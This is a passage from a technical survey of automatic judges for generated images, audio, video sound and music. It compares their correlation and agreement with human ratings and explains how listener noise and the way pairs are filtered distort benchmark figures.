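### GPT-4o and a modest human ceiling

VIEScore, which Ku and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the standard automatic judge for rating images. It prompts a vision-language model to explain its view of an image and then score it. In *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared VIEScore with their own judge, CIGEval, on ImagenHub, a collection of 4,801 images with three human ratings each. The images come from seven tasks, most of which give the generator a picture as well as a prompt. The raters scored how well each image met its conditions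 and how natural it looked, but the comparison uses only the first score.

Older similarity scores agreed poorly with human ratings here. CLIPScore had a Spearman correlation of −0.08 with those ratings on images made from text alone. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Task | Human raters | VIEScore | CIGEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
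| Edit within a marked area | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Edit from text | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Image that follows an outline or depth map | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| New image of a given subject | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Given subject placed in an existing picture | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Two given subjects in one image | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reported average | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

VIEScore already matched the human figure on most tasks. It fell short mainly when the judge had to compare several pictures closely. In one example, an editor had to replace a pair of glasses with a specific pair from another photo. GPT-4o gave the likeness of the glasses 7 out of 10 and the background 9, while the human score was low.

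CIGEval gives GPT-4o tools for such comparisons. One tool locates an object, another darkens everything around it, a third finds the pixels that differ between two images, and a fourth lists the objects in a scene with their attributes. When the glasses were highlighted in both photos, GPT-4o detected that their shapes differed and gave them a 3. The final score is the lowest of the partial scores, so a well-preserved background can't offset a low score for the glasses.

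Wang and colleagues describe CIGEval's average of 0.46 as close to the human 0.47, but this comparison may overstate how well the judge does. If the human figure compares single raters with one another, and the judge's figure compares the judge with the average of three raters, a fourth human rater would reach about 0.58 against that average. GPT-4o would then be clearly worse than another person, even with CIGEval's tools.

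Small differences in this table also deserve little weight, because the selection of images can affect the correlation far more than CIGEval's tools do. Wang and colleagues trained smaller judges on 60% of the collection and tested them, apparently on the remaining 40%. For that test, they also reported new results for VIEScore with GPT-4o, using the same instructions as before. Its correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.31 for images generated from text and rose from 0.48 to 0.71 for new images of a given subject.

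On that smaller set, training raised the average for CIGEval with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.35 to 0.46, slightly above VIEScore with GPT-4o. The model was trained on 2,274 evaluations by GPT-4o, and human scores were used only to select evaluations that came within 0.3 of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A judge trained without human ratings

*DynEval*, from July 2026, does without human ratings in training altogether. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, trained a small VLM to imitate a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-235B, as follows:

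1. They generated 500,000 images with 36 generators, using prompts that people had written. The strongest generators got the hardest prompts, so that every generator would produce some failures.
2. The large model wrote questions about each prompt and scored the image on each question from 1 to 5.
3. It also listed the objects in the image and how they relate, then wrote and scored questions about their shape, texture and completeness.
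4. The researchers kept the 250,000 examples with low scores for their generator's level and trained the small model to write the same kinds of questions and give the same scores.

The final score averages two scores, one for how well the image matches the prompt and one for image quality. Because each of these averages many answers, the scores don't cluster at five values. An image with six to ten objects gets about 32 questions on quality alone.

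As with *TIFA*, averaging can hide a serious flaw. If a ruined face gets a 1 on four of those 32 questions and everything else gets a 5, the quality half is still 4.5. CIGEval takes the lowest partial score instead, so one mistaken low score from the judge decides the result.

The table uses Spearman correlations to compare the 4-billion-parameter version of DynEval with four other judges on seven sets of human ratings. FGA-BLIP2 was trained on human ratings from the EvalMuse collection. GenEval 2, a successor to the object-detector benchmark, combines a list of questions with the probabilities that a VLM assigns to the answers.

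| Human ratings | CLIPScore | VQAScore | FGA-BLIP2 | GenEval 2 | DynEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.77 | – | 0.79 |
| GenAI-Bench | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| TIFA | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| RichHF | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GenEval | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EvalMi | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| T2I-Eval-Bench | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

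DynEval beat FGA-BLIP2 on all seven sets, including the one whose ratings FGA-BLIP2 was trained to predict. A competitive judge can evidently be trained without human labels if it has a good larger model to imitate, though human labels are still needed to test it. Marjit and colleagues also report correlations on four more benchmarks, but they say those benchmarks have no human ratings, so the results don't measure agreement with people.

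A judge's measured agreement with people depends about as much on the set of human ratings as on the judge. DynEval's correlation ranges from 0.49 to 0.80 across the seven sets, a spread slightly larger than its biggest lead over VQAScore on any one set. The order of the judges also changes between sets. FGA-BLIP2 is ahead of GenEval 2 on the TIFA ratings, 0.76 to 0.68, but behind it on RichHF, 0.51 to 0.63. The sets differ in their prompts, their image generators and what annotators rated, so the table can't show which of these differences reverses the order. To find out, researchers would need to have people grade the same images under several sets of instructions.

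## Numerical ratings of sound and music

Automatic judges agree less closely with people when rating sound than when rating images. CLAPScore, the usual automatic measure of how well audio matches its text prompt, typically correlates with listeners' ratings at 0.3 to 0.5, and the best judge trained on such ratings reaches about 0.6 to 0.7. These correlations are better than they look because listeners also disagree a lot with one another.

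### CLAPScore against listeners

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *RELATE* (Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took captioned recordings from the AudioCaps collection and gave each caption to two of four audio generators. Listeners rated how well each clip, real or generated, matched its caption on a scale from 0 to 10. The test portion has 2,598 clips with about three ratings each. To catch careless listeners, the researchers included clips with the wrong captions and excluded anyone whose average rating for these was 1 or more.

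The instructions described only five of the eleven points on the scale. A clip with "a few minor discrepancies" should get an 8, and one with "several minor discrepancies" a 5, so two listeners who notice the same faults could easily give scores three points apart.

Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Human-CLAP*, computed CLAPScores for 2,405 of the test clips and found a Pearson correlation of 0.294 with the mean ratings. They called this low and questioned whether CLAPScore is suitable for evaluating generators. Other studies of the same dataset got noticeably different figures:

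| Study | CLAP model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takano and colleagues | LAION | 0.294 | 0.280 |
| Takano and colleagues | Microsoft | 0.296 | 0.278 |
| Kanamori and colleagues | LAION | 0.375 | 0.351 |
| Kanamori and colleagues | Microsoft | 0.208 | 0.181 |
| Kuan and colleagues | LAION, five versions | 0.369 to 0.448 | 0.351 to 0.432 |
| Lin and colleagues | LAION | 0.437 | 0.411 |

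Kanamori and colleagues used 1,311 clips and Takano and colleagues 2,405, so the sampling error is only 0.02 to 0.03, too small to explain the spread. Model version explains some of it, since the five versions Kuan and colleagues tried differ by almost 0.08 on the same clips. The first two studies also used different subsets of the test clips and different rules for excluding listeners, which may be why Microsoft's model matched LAION's in one study and did much worse in the other.

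CLAPScore's agreement with human ratings also depends on the mix of generators in the test set. For clips from a single generator, Takano and colleagues found Spearman correlations between 0.144 (Tango 2) and 0.332 (AudioLDM 2). For all generated clips together, the correlation was 0.338, higher than for any of the four generators alone, so part of the agreement probably comes from differences in quality between generators. On real recordings it was only 0.201. A test set with a wide range of generators and few real recordings will therefore tend to make CLAPScore look better.

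Kanamori and colleagues found that scores from LAION's model agreed more closely with human ratings for animal sounds (Spearman correlation of 0.438) than for music (0.186).

### How well another listener would do

A second large dataset comes from a competition to build better judges of text relevance. Okamoto, Takizawa and colleagues (2026), in *XACLE Challenge 2026*, collected ratings from native English speakers on the same 0 to 10 scale. The clips are real recordings and the output of eight generators, with 7,500 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for the final test. The organizers report eight listeners per test clip, but their totals (12,000 ratings for 3,000 clips) work out to four.

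Lin and colleagues measured listeners' consistency on the training portions of both datasets with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the correlation between two listeners who rate the same clips. It was 0.449 for RELATE and 0.435 for XACLE. By the reliability formula given earlier, a fifth XACLE listener would have a correlation of about 0.57 with the mean of the other four, and even a perfect judge would reach only 0.87. For RELATE's test clips, which have three listeners each, these correlations would be 0.56 and 0.84.

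On this estimate, a CLAPScore correlation of 0.47 is worse than another listener's, but not dramatically so. Takano and colleagues' 0.294 still looks poor.

The estimate of 0.57 slightly favors automatic judges because it assumes a different listener for each clip, so differences in strictness between listeners count as errors. A single person who rated all 3,000 clips would apply the same standard throughout, as a judge does, and would probably do better.

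With only four ratings per clip, one odd rating can also distort the label. Takano and Yoshida (2026), in *SPO-CLAPScore*, describe a training clip rated 0, 8, 9 and 10. The mean is 6.75, but without the zero it would be 9. They excluded listeners whose ratings were more than five points from everyone else's on over 20% of their clips. This removed only about 2% of the training ratings, so most of the disagreement comes from ordinary listeners.

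### Asking an audio-language model for a rating

Lin and colleagues compared several judges of text relevance on RELATE, XACLE and two smaller test sets, PAM-Audio and Clotho. The table shows Pearson correlations with the mean human rating. The last row repeats the estimates given above.

| Judge | XACLE | RELATE | PAM-Audio | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPScore | 0.472 | 0.437 | 0.493 | 0.396 |
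| ELSA | 0.398 | 0.375 | 0.497 | 0.416 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.162 | 0.063 | 0.319 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.399 | 0.256 | 0.373 | 0.438 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.551 | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.548 |
| Cottage | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.657 | 0.607 |
| Another listener | 0.57 | 0.56 | – | – |

ELSA, a similarity score from 2026, was designed to fix CLAPScore's weakness on prompts that name several sounds. It separates the clip into the sounds the prompt mentions and checks each one, as well as comparing the whole clip. In this comparison the extra checks didn't help much, and ELSA did worse than plain CLAPScore on the two larger datasets.

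Gemini-3.1 Pro agreed with listeners best among the models without special training, and on XACLE it came close to the agreement estimated for another listener. The open models did worse than CLAPScore on most test sets, and Qwen2.5-Omni's ratings on RELATE were almost unrelated to the listeners' ratings.

Qwen2.5-Omni tends to repeat the caption and then agree with it, as it did with the droning motor, which it rated 4.50 and listeners rated 2.10. Another clip, captioned "A bug chirps once and then starts chirping repetitively", had repetitive chirping from the start. The model wrote that the caption doesn't mention the single chirp and rated the clip 4.50, while listeners rated it 2.00. The model also gave 4.50 to a clip of ducks without the requested wind and splashes, which listeners rated 2.80. Because the model rates most clips 4.50, its ratings can't correlate highly with those of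 listeners.

The model did poorly in these examples, but its performance depends heavily on the instructions. Kuan and colleagues gave the same Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the guidelines written for the human listeners, and its correlation on RELATE was 0.435 instead of 0.063. Lin and colleagues' prompt explained only the two ends of the scale and asked the model to reason step by step before giving a score to two decimal places. I suspect the lack of descriptions for the scores in between matters more than the reasoning, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

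Kuan and colleagues got even better results without asking for a rating. They asked the model whether the clip contains the described sounds, and their AQAScore uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Method | RELATE | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.556 | 0.589 |
| AQAScore with Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.508 | 0.538 |
| CLAPScore, five versions | 0.351 to 0.432 | 0.377 to 0.477 |
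| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, written rating | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, description compared with the prompt | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4-Audio, written rating | 0.347 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, written rating | 0.388 | 0.293 |

Using the probability instead of a written rating raised the correlation by 0.16 on RELATE and 0.19 on PAM, with the same model and clips. As with the Baton clips, the probabilities evidently contain information that written answers lack.

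The method's accuracy depends on how the model was trained. On RELATE, the version of Audio Flamingo 3 tuned for conversation reached 0.389, compared with 0.508 for the base version. Kuan and colleagues suggest that tuning for chat may make the probabilities too extreme to be useful.

AQAScore's advantage over CLAPScore shrinks when they compare clips made from the same prompt. Kuan and colleagues paired such clips from RELATE and kept the pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points. AQAScore picked the clip that listeners preferred in 77.6% of pairs, and the best version of CLAPScore did so in 76.0%. Over the whole dataset, however, that version of CLAPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.364, compared with 0.556 for AQAScore. CLAPScore's main weakness seems to be that its scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a 0.4 may be a good score for one caption and a bad one for another.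 This is a serious problem when finding the bad clips in a mixed collection, but a minor one when choosing between two versions of the same sound.

### Training on listeners' ratings

CLAP's original training treats every caption in its data as a perfect match for its recording, even when the caption leaves out half of what can be heard. Takano and colleagues continued the training of LAION-CLAP with 1,925 rated clips from RELATE so that the similarity itself would approximate the human rating. Their best version reduces

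$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{weighted}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|a_i - \max(0, s_i)\bigr|$$

Here *a* is the mean rating divided by 10 and *s* is the cosine similarity. The first term is CLAP's usual loss, with each pair weighted in proportion to its rating. The second is the average gap between *a* and *s*. If listeners gave a clip a mean rating of 3 and its similarity is 0.6, the gap is 0.3, and training pushes the similarity down, whereas the original loss would have pushed it up.

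The Spearman correlation rose from 0.280 to 0.457. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second term, which reached 0.453 without the first, while the weighted loss alone reached 0.383. On generated clips only, the correlation rose from 0.338 to 0.583. The test clips came from the same four generators and the same kind of listening test as the training clips, so the gain could be smaller with other generators or listening tests.

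Entrants in the XACLE competition took such training further. Eighteen teams submitted 48 systems, and 16 of the teams beat the organizers' baseline, a small trained model with a Spearman correlation of 0.334. The winner reached 0.640, and the top six were within 0.03 of one another. Comparing with this baseline overstates the progress, because ordinary CLAPScore, with no training on ratings, reaches 0.398 on the same test.

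CLAP embeddings evidently contain more information about relevance than their cosine similarity captures. Of the 48 systems, 34 used encoders derived from CLAP. According to *Stacking Complementary CLAP Embeddings for Improving Text-Audio Alignment Correspondence Scoring*, a system built on a single frozen Microsoft CLAP model reached 0.552, and combining several CLAP models improved on that. Large models weren't necessary. The correlation between a system's size and its result was only 0.36, and the second-place team predicted the ratings with support vector regression, a method that predates deep learning.

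In third place, with 0.632, was an audio-language model. Tsutsumi, Tanaka and Shiota (2026), in *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge*, trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to write captions for 273,000 clips.
2. It learned to predict the scores of a CLAP model that had itself been tuned on the competition's ratings. This stage used about a million pairs, many of them deliberately mismatched.
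3. It learned from the 7,500 human-rated clips.

Training with the last stage alone, on a few thousand human ratings, gave a Spearman correlation of 0.574 on the validation clips. Adding the second stage, which trained the model to predict a CLAP model's scores for a million pairs, raised the correlation to 0.669. Adding the first stage made almost no further difference (0.674). The CLAP model itself reached only 0.602, so its scores were evidently useful for pretraining even though they matched human ratings clearly less well than the final model's did.

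Tsutsumi and colleagues trained their model to put clips in the right order, but the scores it gave were inaccurate. Its mean squared error was 9.6, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up, which corresponds to typical errors of 3.1 and 1.7 points on the 11-point scale. The competition ranked systems by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of these errors did not affect the model's placing. It would matter to someone who wanted to discard every clip below a 5.

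Takano and Yoshida, who came sixth with 0.614, addressed differences in strictness between listeners. They replaced each rating *x* with its distance from that listener's own average, in standard deviations:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{listener}}}{\sigma_{\text{listener}}}$$

If one listener's ratings average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a 7 from the first becomes −1 and a 6 from the second becomes +1, so the lower rating becomes the more favorable. On the validation clips, rescaling ratings this way cut the mean squared error from 6.7 to 3.3. But the training listeners gave an average of only about 13 ratings each. Someone who happened to get mostly good clips would look lenient, and the correction would wrongly lower their ratings.

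### Cottage's two stages

Cottage, the best judge in the earlier table, is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after two stages of further training. For the first stage, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1 Pro each training clip with its mean human rating, and asked for reasoning that leads to that rating without revealing that the rating was provided. Cottage then learned to produce both the reasoning and the rating. One risk is that Gemini may invent a fault to justify a low rating caused by one careless listener.

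The second stage is reinforcement learning. Cottage grades each clip eight times, which gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for the clip. For the *k*-th rating *s* of clip *i*, the probability that this clip is better than clip *j* is

$$p_k(i,j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_k(i) - \mu(j)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(i)+\sigma^2(j)+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose Cottage rates a clip at 3.5, another clip has a mean of 3.0, and the variances are 0.09 and 0.16. The difference of 0.5 is then one standard deviation, and the probability is 0.84. If listeners also preferred the first clip, the rating earns a reward of √0.84 = 0.92, and if they preferred the second, √0.16 = 0.40. The preference reward averages this over all the other clips in the batch.

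If the eight ratings vary widely, the probability stays close to 0.5, so a guess has little effect on Cottage's reward. However, the reward uses only the order of the human ratings, so a 3.1 counts as better than a 3.0 just as surely as a 5 counts as better than a 1. With ratings this noisy, the order of the 3.1 and the 3.0 could easily be wrong.

Cottage's first training stage produced correlations with human ratings of between 0.52 and 0.61 on the four relevance tests. Reinforcement learning added 0.05 to 0.08 on each, for a final range of 0.59 to 0.69. Two of the test sets, PAM-Audio and Clotho, came from other projects with other listeners, so Cottage's agreement extends beyond the people who rated its training clips. Its correlation on XACLE is 0.685, well above the 0.57 estimated for another listener. On RELATE it is 0.594, slightly above the estimate of 0.56.

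Comparing the trained model with Qwen2.5-Omni's 0.063 on RELATE exaggerates the benefit of training, because AQAScore reaches a Pearson correlation of 0.544 there using Qwen2.5-Omni without any training. Lin and colleagues didn't test AQAScore, but judging by the published figures, training improved on AQAScore by about 0.05 on RELATE and perhaps 0.14 on PAM.

Cottage's explanations have some value of their own. Three annotators compared them with other models' explanations for 50 clips, without knowing which model wrote each one. Leaving out ties, they preferred Cottage's relevance explanations to Qwen2.5-Omni's 75.7% of the time, and to those from the version of Cottage without reinforcement learning 55.1% of the time. The second figure is too close to 50% to mean much with at most 150 comparisons.

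### Overall quality

On both RELATE and XACLE, the correlation between relevance ratings and quality ratings was no higher than 0.34. Noise in the ratings lowers this figure, but correcting for the noise in both sets would raise it to at most about 0.47. A judge of relevance therefore can't replace a judge of quality.

Two specialized scores existed before Cottage. PAM is built on CLAP and grades a clip's quality without a reference recording. (The PAM-Audio test set comes from the same project.) Audiobox-Aesthetics was Meta's attempt to predict four separate qualities, using about 97,000 real recordings with three human ratings each. Lin and colleagues compared both with listeners' ratings of overall quality, again by Pearson correlation:

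| Judge | PAM-Audio | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| PAM | 0.587 | 0.445 |
| Audiobox: production quality | 0.355 | 0.465 |
| Audiobox: production complexity | 0.092 | −0.148 |
| Audiobox: content enjoyment | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| Audiobox: content usefulness | 0.396 | 0.487 |
| CLAPScore | 0.379 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 0.404 | 0.512 |
| Cottage | 0.611 | 0.559 |

PAM was nearly as good as Cottage on the clips from its own project but not on Clotho. A different one of the four Audiobox scores did best on each test set, so a researcher wouldn't know in advance which to use. Training on real recordings alone probably hurt Audiobox, as it did WavLM. Despite its name, the "production quality" score was trained on annotators' grades of something narrower than how good a clip sounds overall.

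Listeners agree less on quality than on relevance. In the ratings collected to train Cottage, the intraclass correlation was about 0.32 for quality and 0.44 for relevance. With that level of agreement on quality, a sixth listener's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the mean of the other five. If PAM-Audio and Clotho used as many listeners, and those listeners were about as consistent, Gemini-3.1 Pro would match their mean rating about as well as another listener would, and Cottage would match it better.

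Qwen2.5-Omni rated the quality of a hissing, muffled clip of a jackhammer at 5.00 because it mistook the clip for a clean recording of an idling engine. Listeners gave the clip 2.60.

### Sound that comes with video

Agreement is lower still when the sound belongs to a video. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made videos from 300 real users' prompts with Sora 2 and Veo 3, two generators from 2025 that produce picture and sound together. Six doctoral students rated the videos from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Qwen3-Omni judged them too, with a separate instruction for each quality. The table shows the Spearman correlations of Qwen3-Omni and the best specialized score with the students' ratings, for each quality that involves sound.

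| What people rated | Specialized score | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Qwen3-Omni, Sora 2 | Qwen3-Omni, Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fits the prompt | ImageBind | 0.165 | 0.294 | 0.345 | 0.259 |
| Sound fits the picture | ImageBind | 0.209 | 0.316 | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| Timing of sound and picture | Synchformer | 0.220 | 0.286 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| Audio quality | – | – | – | 0.181 | 0.103 |
| Audio aesthetics | Audiobox: complexity | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.149 |

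ImageBind is an embedding model for images, sound and text, and Synchformer detects whether sound and picture are synchronized. CLAPScore's correlations with human ratings of how well the sound fits the prompt were 0.161 and 0.220. With 300 videos per generator, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.11, so Qwen3-Omni's lead on that question is convincing only for Sora 2.

The figures are low partly because many of the prompts don't mention sound. For a prompt about a city in autumn, a generator may add traffic, a narrator or gentle piano music, and it isn't obvious which fits best. People were lenient about this and rated the sound's relevance to the prompt at about 3.8 on average. Qwen3-Omni's average ratings were 2.5 for Sora 2 and 2.2 for Veo 3.

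Qwen3-Omni's ratings for timing were instead too high, with averages above 4.2 where people gave about 3.5. The model processes only a few frames per second. Even at five, the frames are 0.2 seconds apart, which is too far to check whether lips match speech. Giving it more frames didn't consistently help, possibly because it was also trained at low frame rates.

The Audiobox score for production complexity had the highest correlation with human ratings of audio aesthetics, although its correlation with ratings of sound-effect quality in the previous table was negligible or negative. The raters here liked melodious music and expressive speech, which a complex soundtrack is more likely to contain. A good correlation for one kind of audio evidently doesn't carry over to another, even when raters answer similar questions.

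### Music

Researchers who build judges of music increasingly avoid ratings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, argue that people use rating scales differently, that the same person's standards drift between sessions, and that both problems are worse for music because so much depends on taste. Someone who dislikes jazz may rate every jazz clip low and still be able to pick the better of two. Their judge therefore learns from choices between pairs, although it gives each clip its own score. The probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is

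$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 mean a 73% chance that A wins. Only differences between scores have a meaning. A score of 1.2 on its own doesn't mean that a clip is good.

TuneJury passes the clip and its prompt through frozen encoders, including LAION-CLAP, and a small network converts their output into a score. It was trained on about 17,500 pairs of clips and picked the clip people preferred in 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs. Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the pairs. It was 67.4% on AIME, the largest source, and 90.8% on SongEval. SongEval consists of ratings by professional musicians, and Kim and colleagues excluded the harder pairs by using only those whose mean ratings differed by at least half a point.

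The gap between TuneJury's two scores helps predict whether its choice is right. When the scores were almost equal, it was right about 46% of the time, no better than chance. When they were furthest apart, it was right about 97% of the time.

The closest competitor is CMI-RM, a judge introduced in *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark also covers music made from lyrics or from a reference recording. CMI-RM was trained first on 110,000 pairs labeled by Qwen3-Omni and then on a much smaller set of human labels. The benchmark includes 500 rated clips from PAM and 413 from MusicEval, a collection with expert ratings. On these clips, TuneJury's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.17 higher than that of a version of CMI-RM trained on human labels alone. The full CMI-RM did about as well as TuneJury, so the machine-made labels helped about as much as TuneJury's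 additional human labels.

Human performance is easier to estimate for pairs than for ratings. Three annotators judged all 500 of Ma and colleagues' test pairs and agreed with the original labels on 75.2% for musicality and 75.0% for fit with the instructions. If each pair has a right answer and annotators make independent errors, each annotator is right about 85% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the original labels on only about 85% of pairs. Ma and colleagues present it as a significant gap that even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggles to exceed 80%, but a judge in the high seventies would be doing well compared with the annotators' 75%.

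Kim and colleagues ran a similar check. Two of them judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, a public site where users vote between two pieces of music. TuneJury agreed with the users' votes about as often as the two researchers did. With 30 pairs, the margin of error is around 17 points, so the result shows little more than that TuneJury is not a very bad judge.

A preference score for music mostly reflects how good a clip sounds, and only partly whether it fits the prompt. The annotators for one of TuneJury's data sources never saw the prompts. Kim and colleagues tried to isolate relevance by subtracting a clip's score without its prompt from its score with the prompt, but this failed. A small separate network trained on about 900 clips with relevance ratings did better, reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.444 with the part of the relevance ratings that musicality doesn't explain. It was still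 improving with more data when all the rated clips had been used.

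## Choosing the better of two outputs

In a paired comparison, a person and the automatic judge each pick the better of two outputs made from the same prompt. This avoids differences in how strictly people use a rating scale. It also seems to help models, which gave more reliable results in *AudioJudge* when they compared two speech clips than when they scored each clip alone.

A judge that guesses between two outputs agrees with people half the time. It could therefore reach 60% agreement by recognizing the better output in only 20 of 100 pairs and guessing on the other 80. Most published rates for images and audio lie between 50% and 80%, and they depend heavily on which pairs the researchers kept.

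### Ties and changes of mind

People sometimes find two outputs equally good, and models sometimes pick a different output when the order changes. Suppose people have a clear preference in each of 100 pairs, and a judge sees every pair in both orders. In 50 pairs it picks the people's choice both times, in 10 it picks the other output both times, and in 40 it picks whichever output comes first. Its agreement rate depends on what the researcher does with those 40 pairs:

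| Rule for the 40 inconsistent pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count each order as a separate answer | 70% |
| Count the pair as a tie and give half credit | 70% |
| Count the pair as a tie and give no credit | 50% |
| Leave the pair out | 83% |

Researchers use versions of all these rules, so two agreement rates can differ by 30 points when the judges' answers are identical.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

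*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for images. The benchmark, which first appeared in December 2025, has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together (as in an illustrated story), and solving visual puzzles. The outputs come from 23 models and agents.

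For the first three tasks, three professional annotators graded each pair without knowing which generator had made which output. They rated both outputs on prompt adherence, image quality and any lettering, then gave an overall preference on a 7-point scale. The automatic judges received similar instructions and saw each pair in both orders. Each order counted as a separate answer, so a judge that always picked the first output would score exactly 50%.

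| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Text with images | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| Human annotators with one another | 95.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | – |

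GPT-4o averages just under 60%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for grading the best generators. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is the newest judge in the table. It leads GPT-5 by only about one point on editing, less than the margin of error of nearly three points.

Older automatic scores did worse on images made from text. CLIPScore agreed with people 51.0% of the time, no better than guessing. VQAScore, which uses a model's probability of answering "Yes", reached 58.3% with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same model reached only 50.4% when it had to write down its choice. On audio, too, the probability of "Yes" agreed with people better than written answers did.

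Training on human preferences also helps. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on edits of a single image from 57.8% to 67.2%, about the same as the score of the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

Judges agree with people less often when both outputs come from the same generator, because the differences tend to be smaller. On text-to-image tasks, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of these pairs, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators. Same-generator pairs make up 57.4% of the benchmark, so the same judge would show higher agreement on a benchmark with fewer of them.

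Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps little. Taking the majority vote of nine answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 71.3% to 72.5% and didn't improve the Qwen3-VL models. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to repeat their mistakes.

On the visual puzzles, the judges strongly preferred answers with sketches. Annotators had checked whether each answer and its reasoning were correct, and each pair contained one sound answer and one flawed one. When only one answer in a pair included a sketch, GPT-5 picked the sound answer 88% of the time if it had the sketch and 39% of the time if it didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 86% and 70%.

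A judge that agrees with people on about 70% of hard pairs can still be useful. Hu and colleagues had the generator FLUX make eight images for each prompt and let GPT-5 choose the best one in a knockout tournament. FLUX's score on a separate benchmark rose from 73% to 79%.

### What the two filters do

The large gap between judges and people in this benchmark depends partly on how Hu and colleagues selected the pairs. They had nine models judge every candidate pair in both orders and discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed, so that annotators would work on pairs that can separate good judges from bad ones.

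This first filter removes fewer pairs than one might expect. A model that always picks the first image casts one vote for each side, so two such models would leave the winner with at most 16 votes, or 89%, and the pair would stay in. The filter also discards pairs on which the models agree on the wrong answer, but most of the discarded pairs were presumably easy enough for any decent judge to get right.

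Hu and colleagues' second filter removed a pair if the three ratings were more than four points apart, if their average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the majority vote was a tie. Only about half of the 5,900 pairs remained. Reviewers at the annotation company also looked into disagreements and corrected judgments that seemed unfounded. The human figures of 95% to 96% therefore come from pairs selected for human agreement.

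Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree can produce high agreement even when their choices are random. If three people chose by tossing coins, they would all agree on about a quarter of the pairs, and a researcher who kept only those pairs would report 100% agreement among them.

A hypothetical set of 100 pairs shows how the filters affect people and judges. In 40 pairs, one output is obviously better, and both people and the judge always pick it. In another 30, one output has a subtle flaw that people always notice, while the judge picks the better output 70% of the time. The last 30 are matters of taste, and both people and the judge choose at random.

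| Pairs kept | Two people agree | The judge agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 85% | 76% |
| All except matters of taste | 100% | 87% |
| All except obvious pairs | 75% | 60% |
| Only pairs with a subtle flaw | 100% | 70% |

Removing pairs that are a matter of taste raises the human figure most, and removing obvious pairs lowers the judge's figure most. Applying both filters widens the gap from 9 points to 30, with the same people and the same judge.

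Both filters make sense for ranking judges, which requires reliable labels and pairs that some judges get wrong. But Gemini 3 Pro would probably agree with people on clear preferences more often than its 74.4% score suggests. For example, if the first filter had removed a third of the pairs and Gemini 3 Pro were right on 95% of those, including them would raise its agreement to about 81%. The human figure is too high for ordinary pairs, because many of them are close calls.

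### Pairs without a consensus filter

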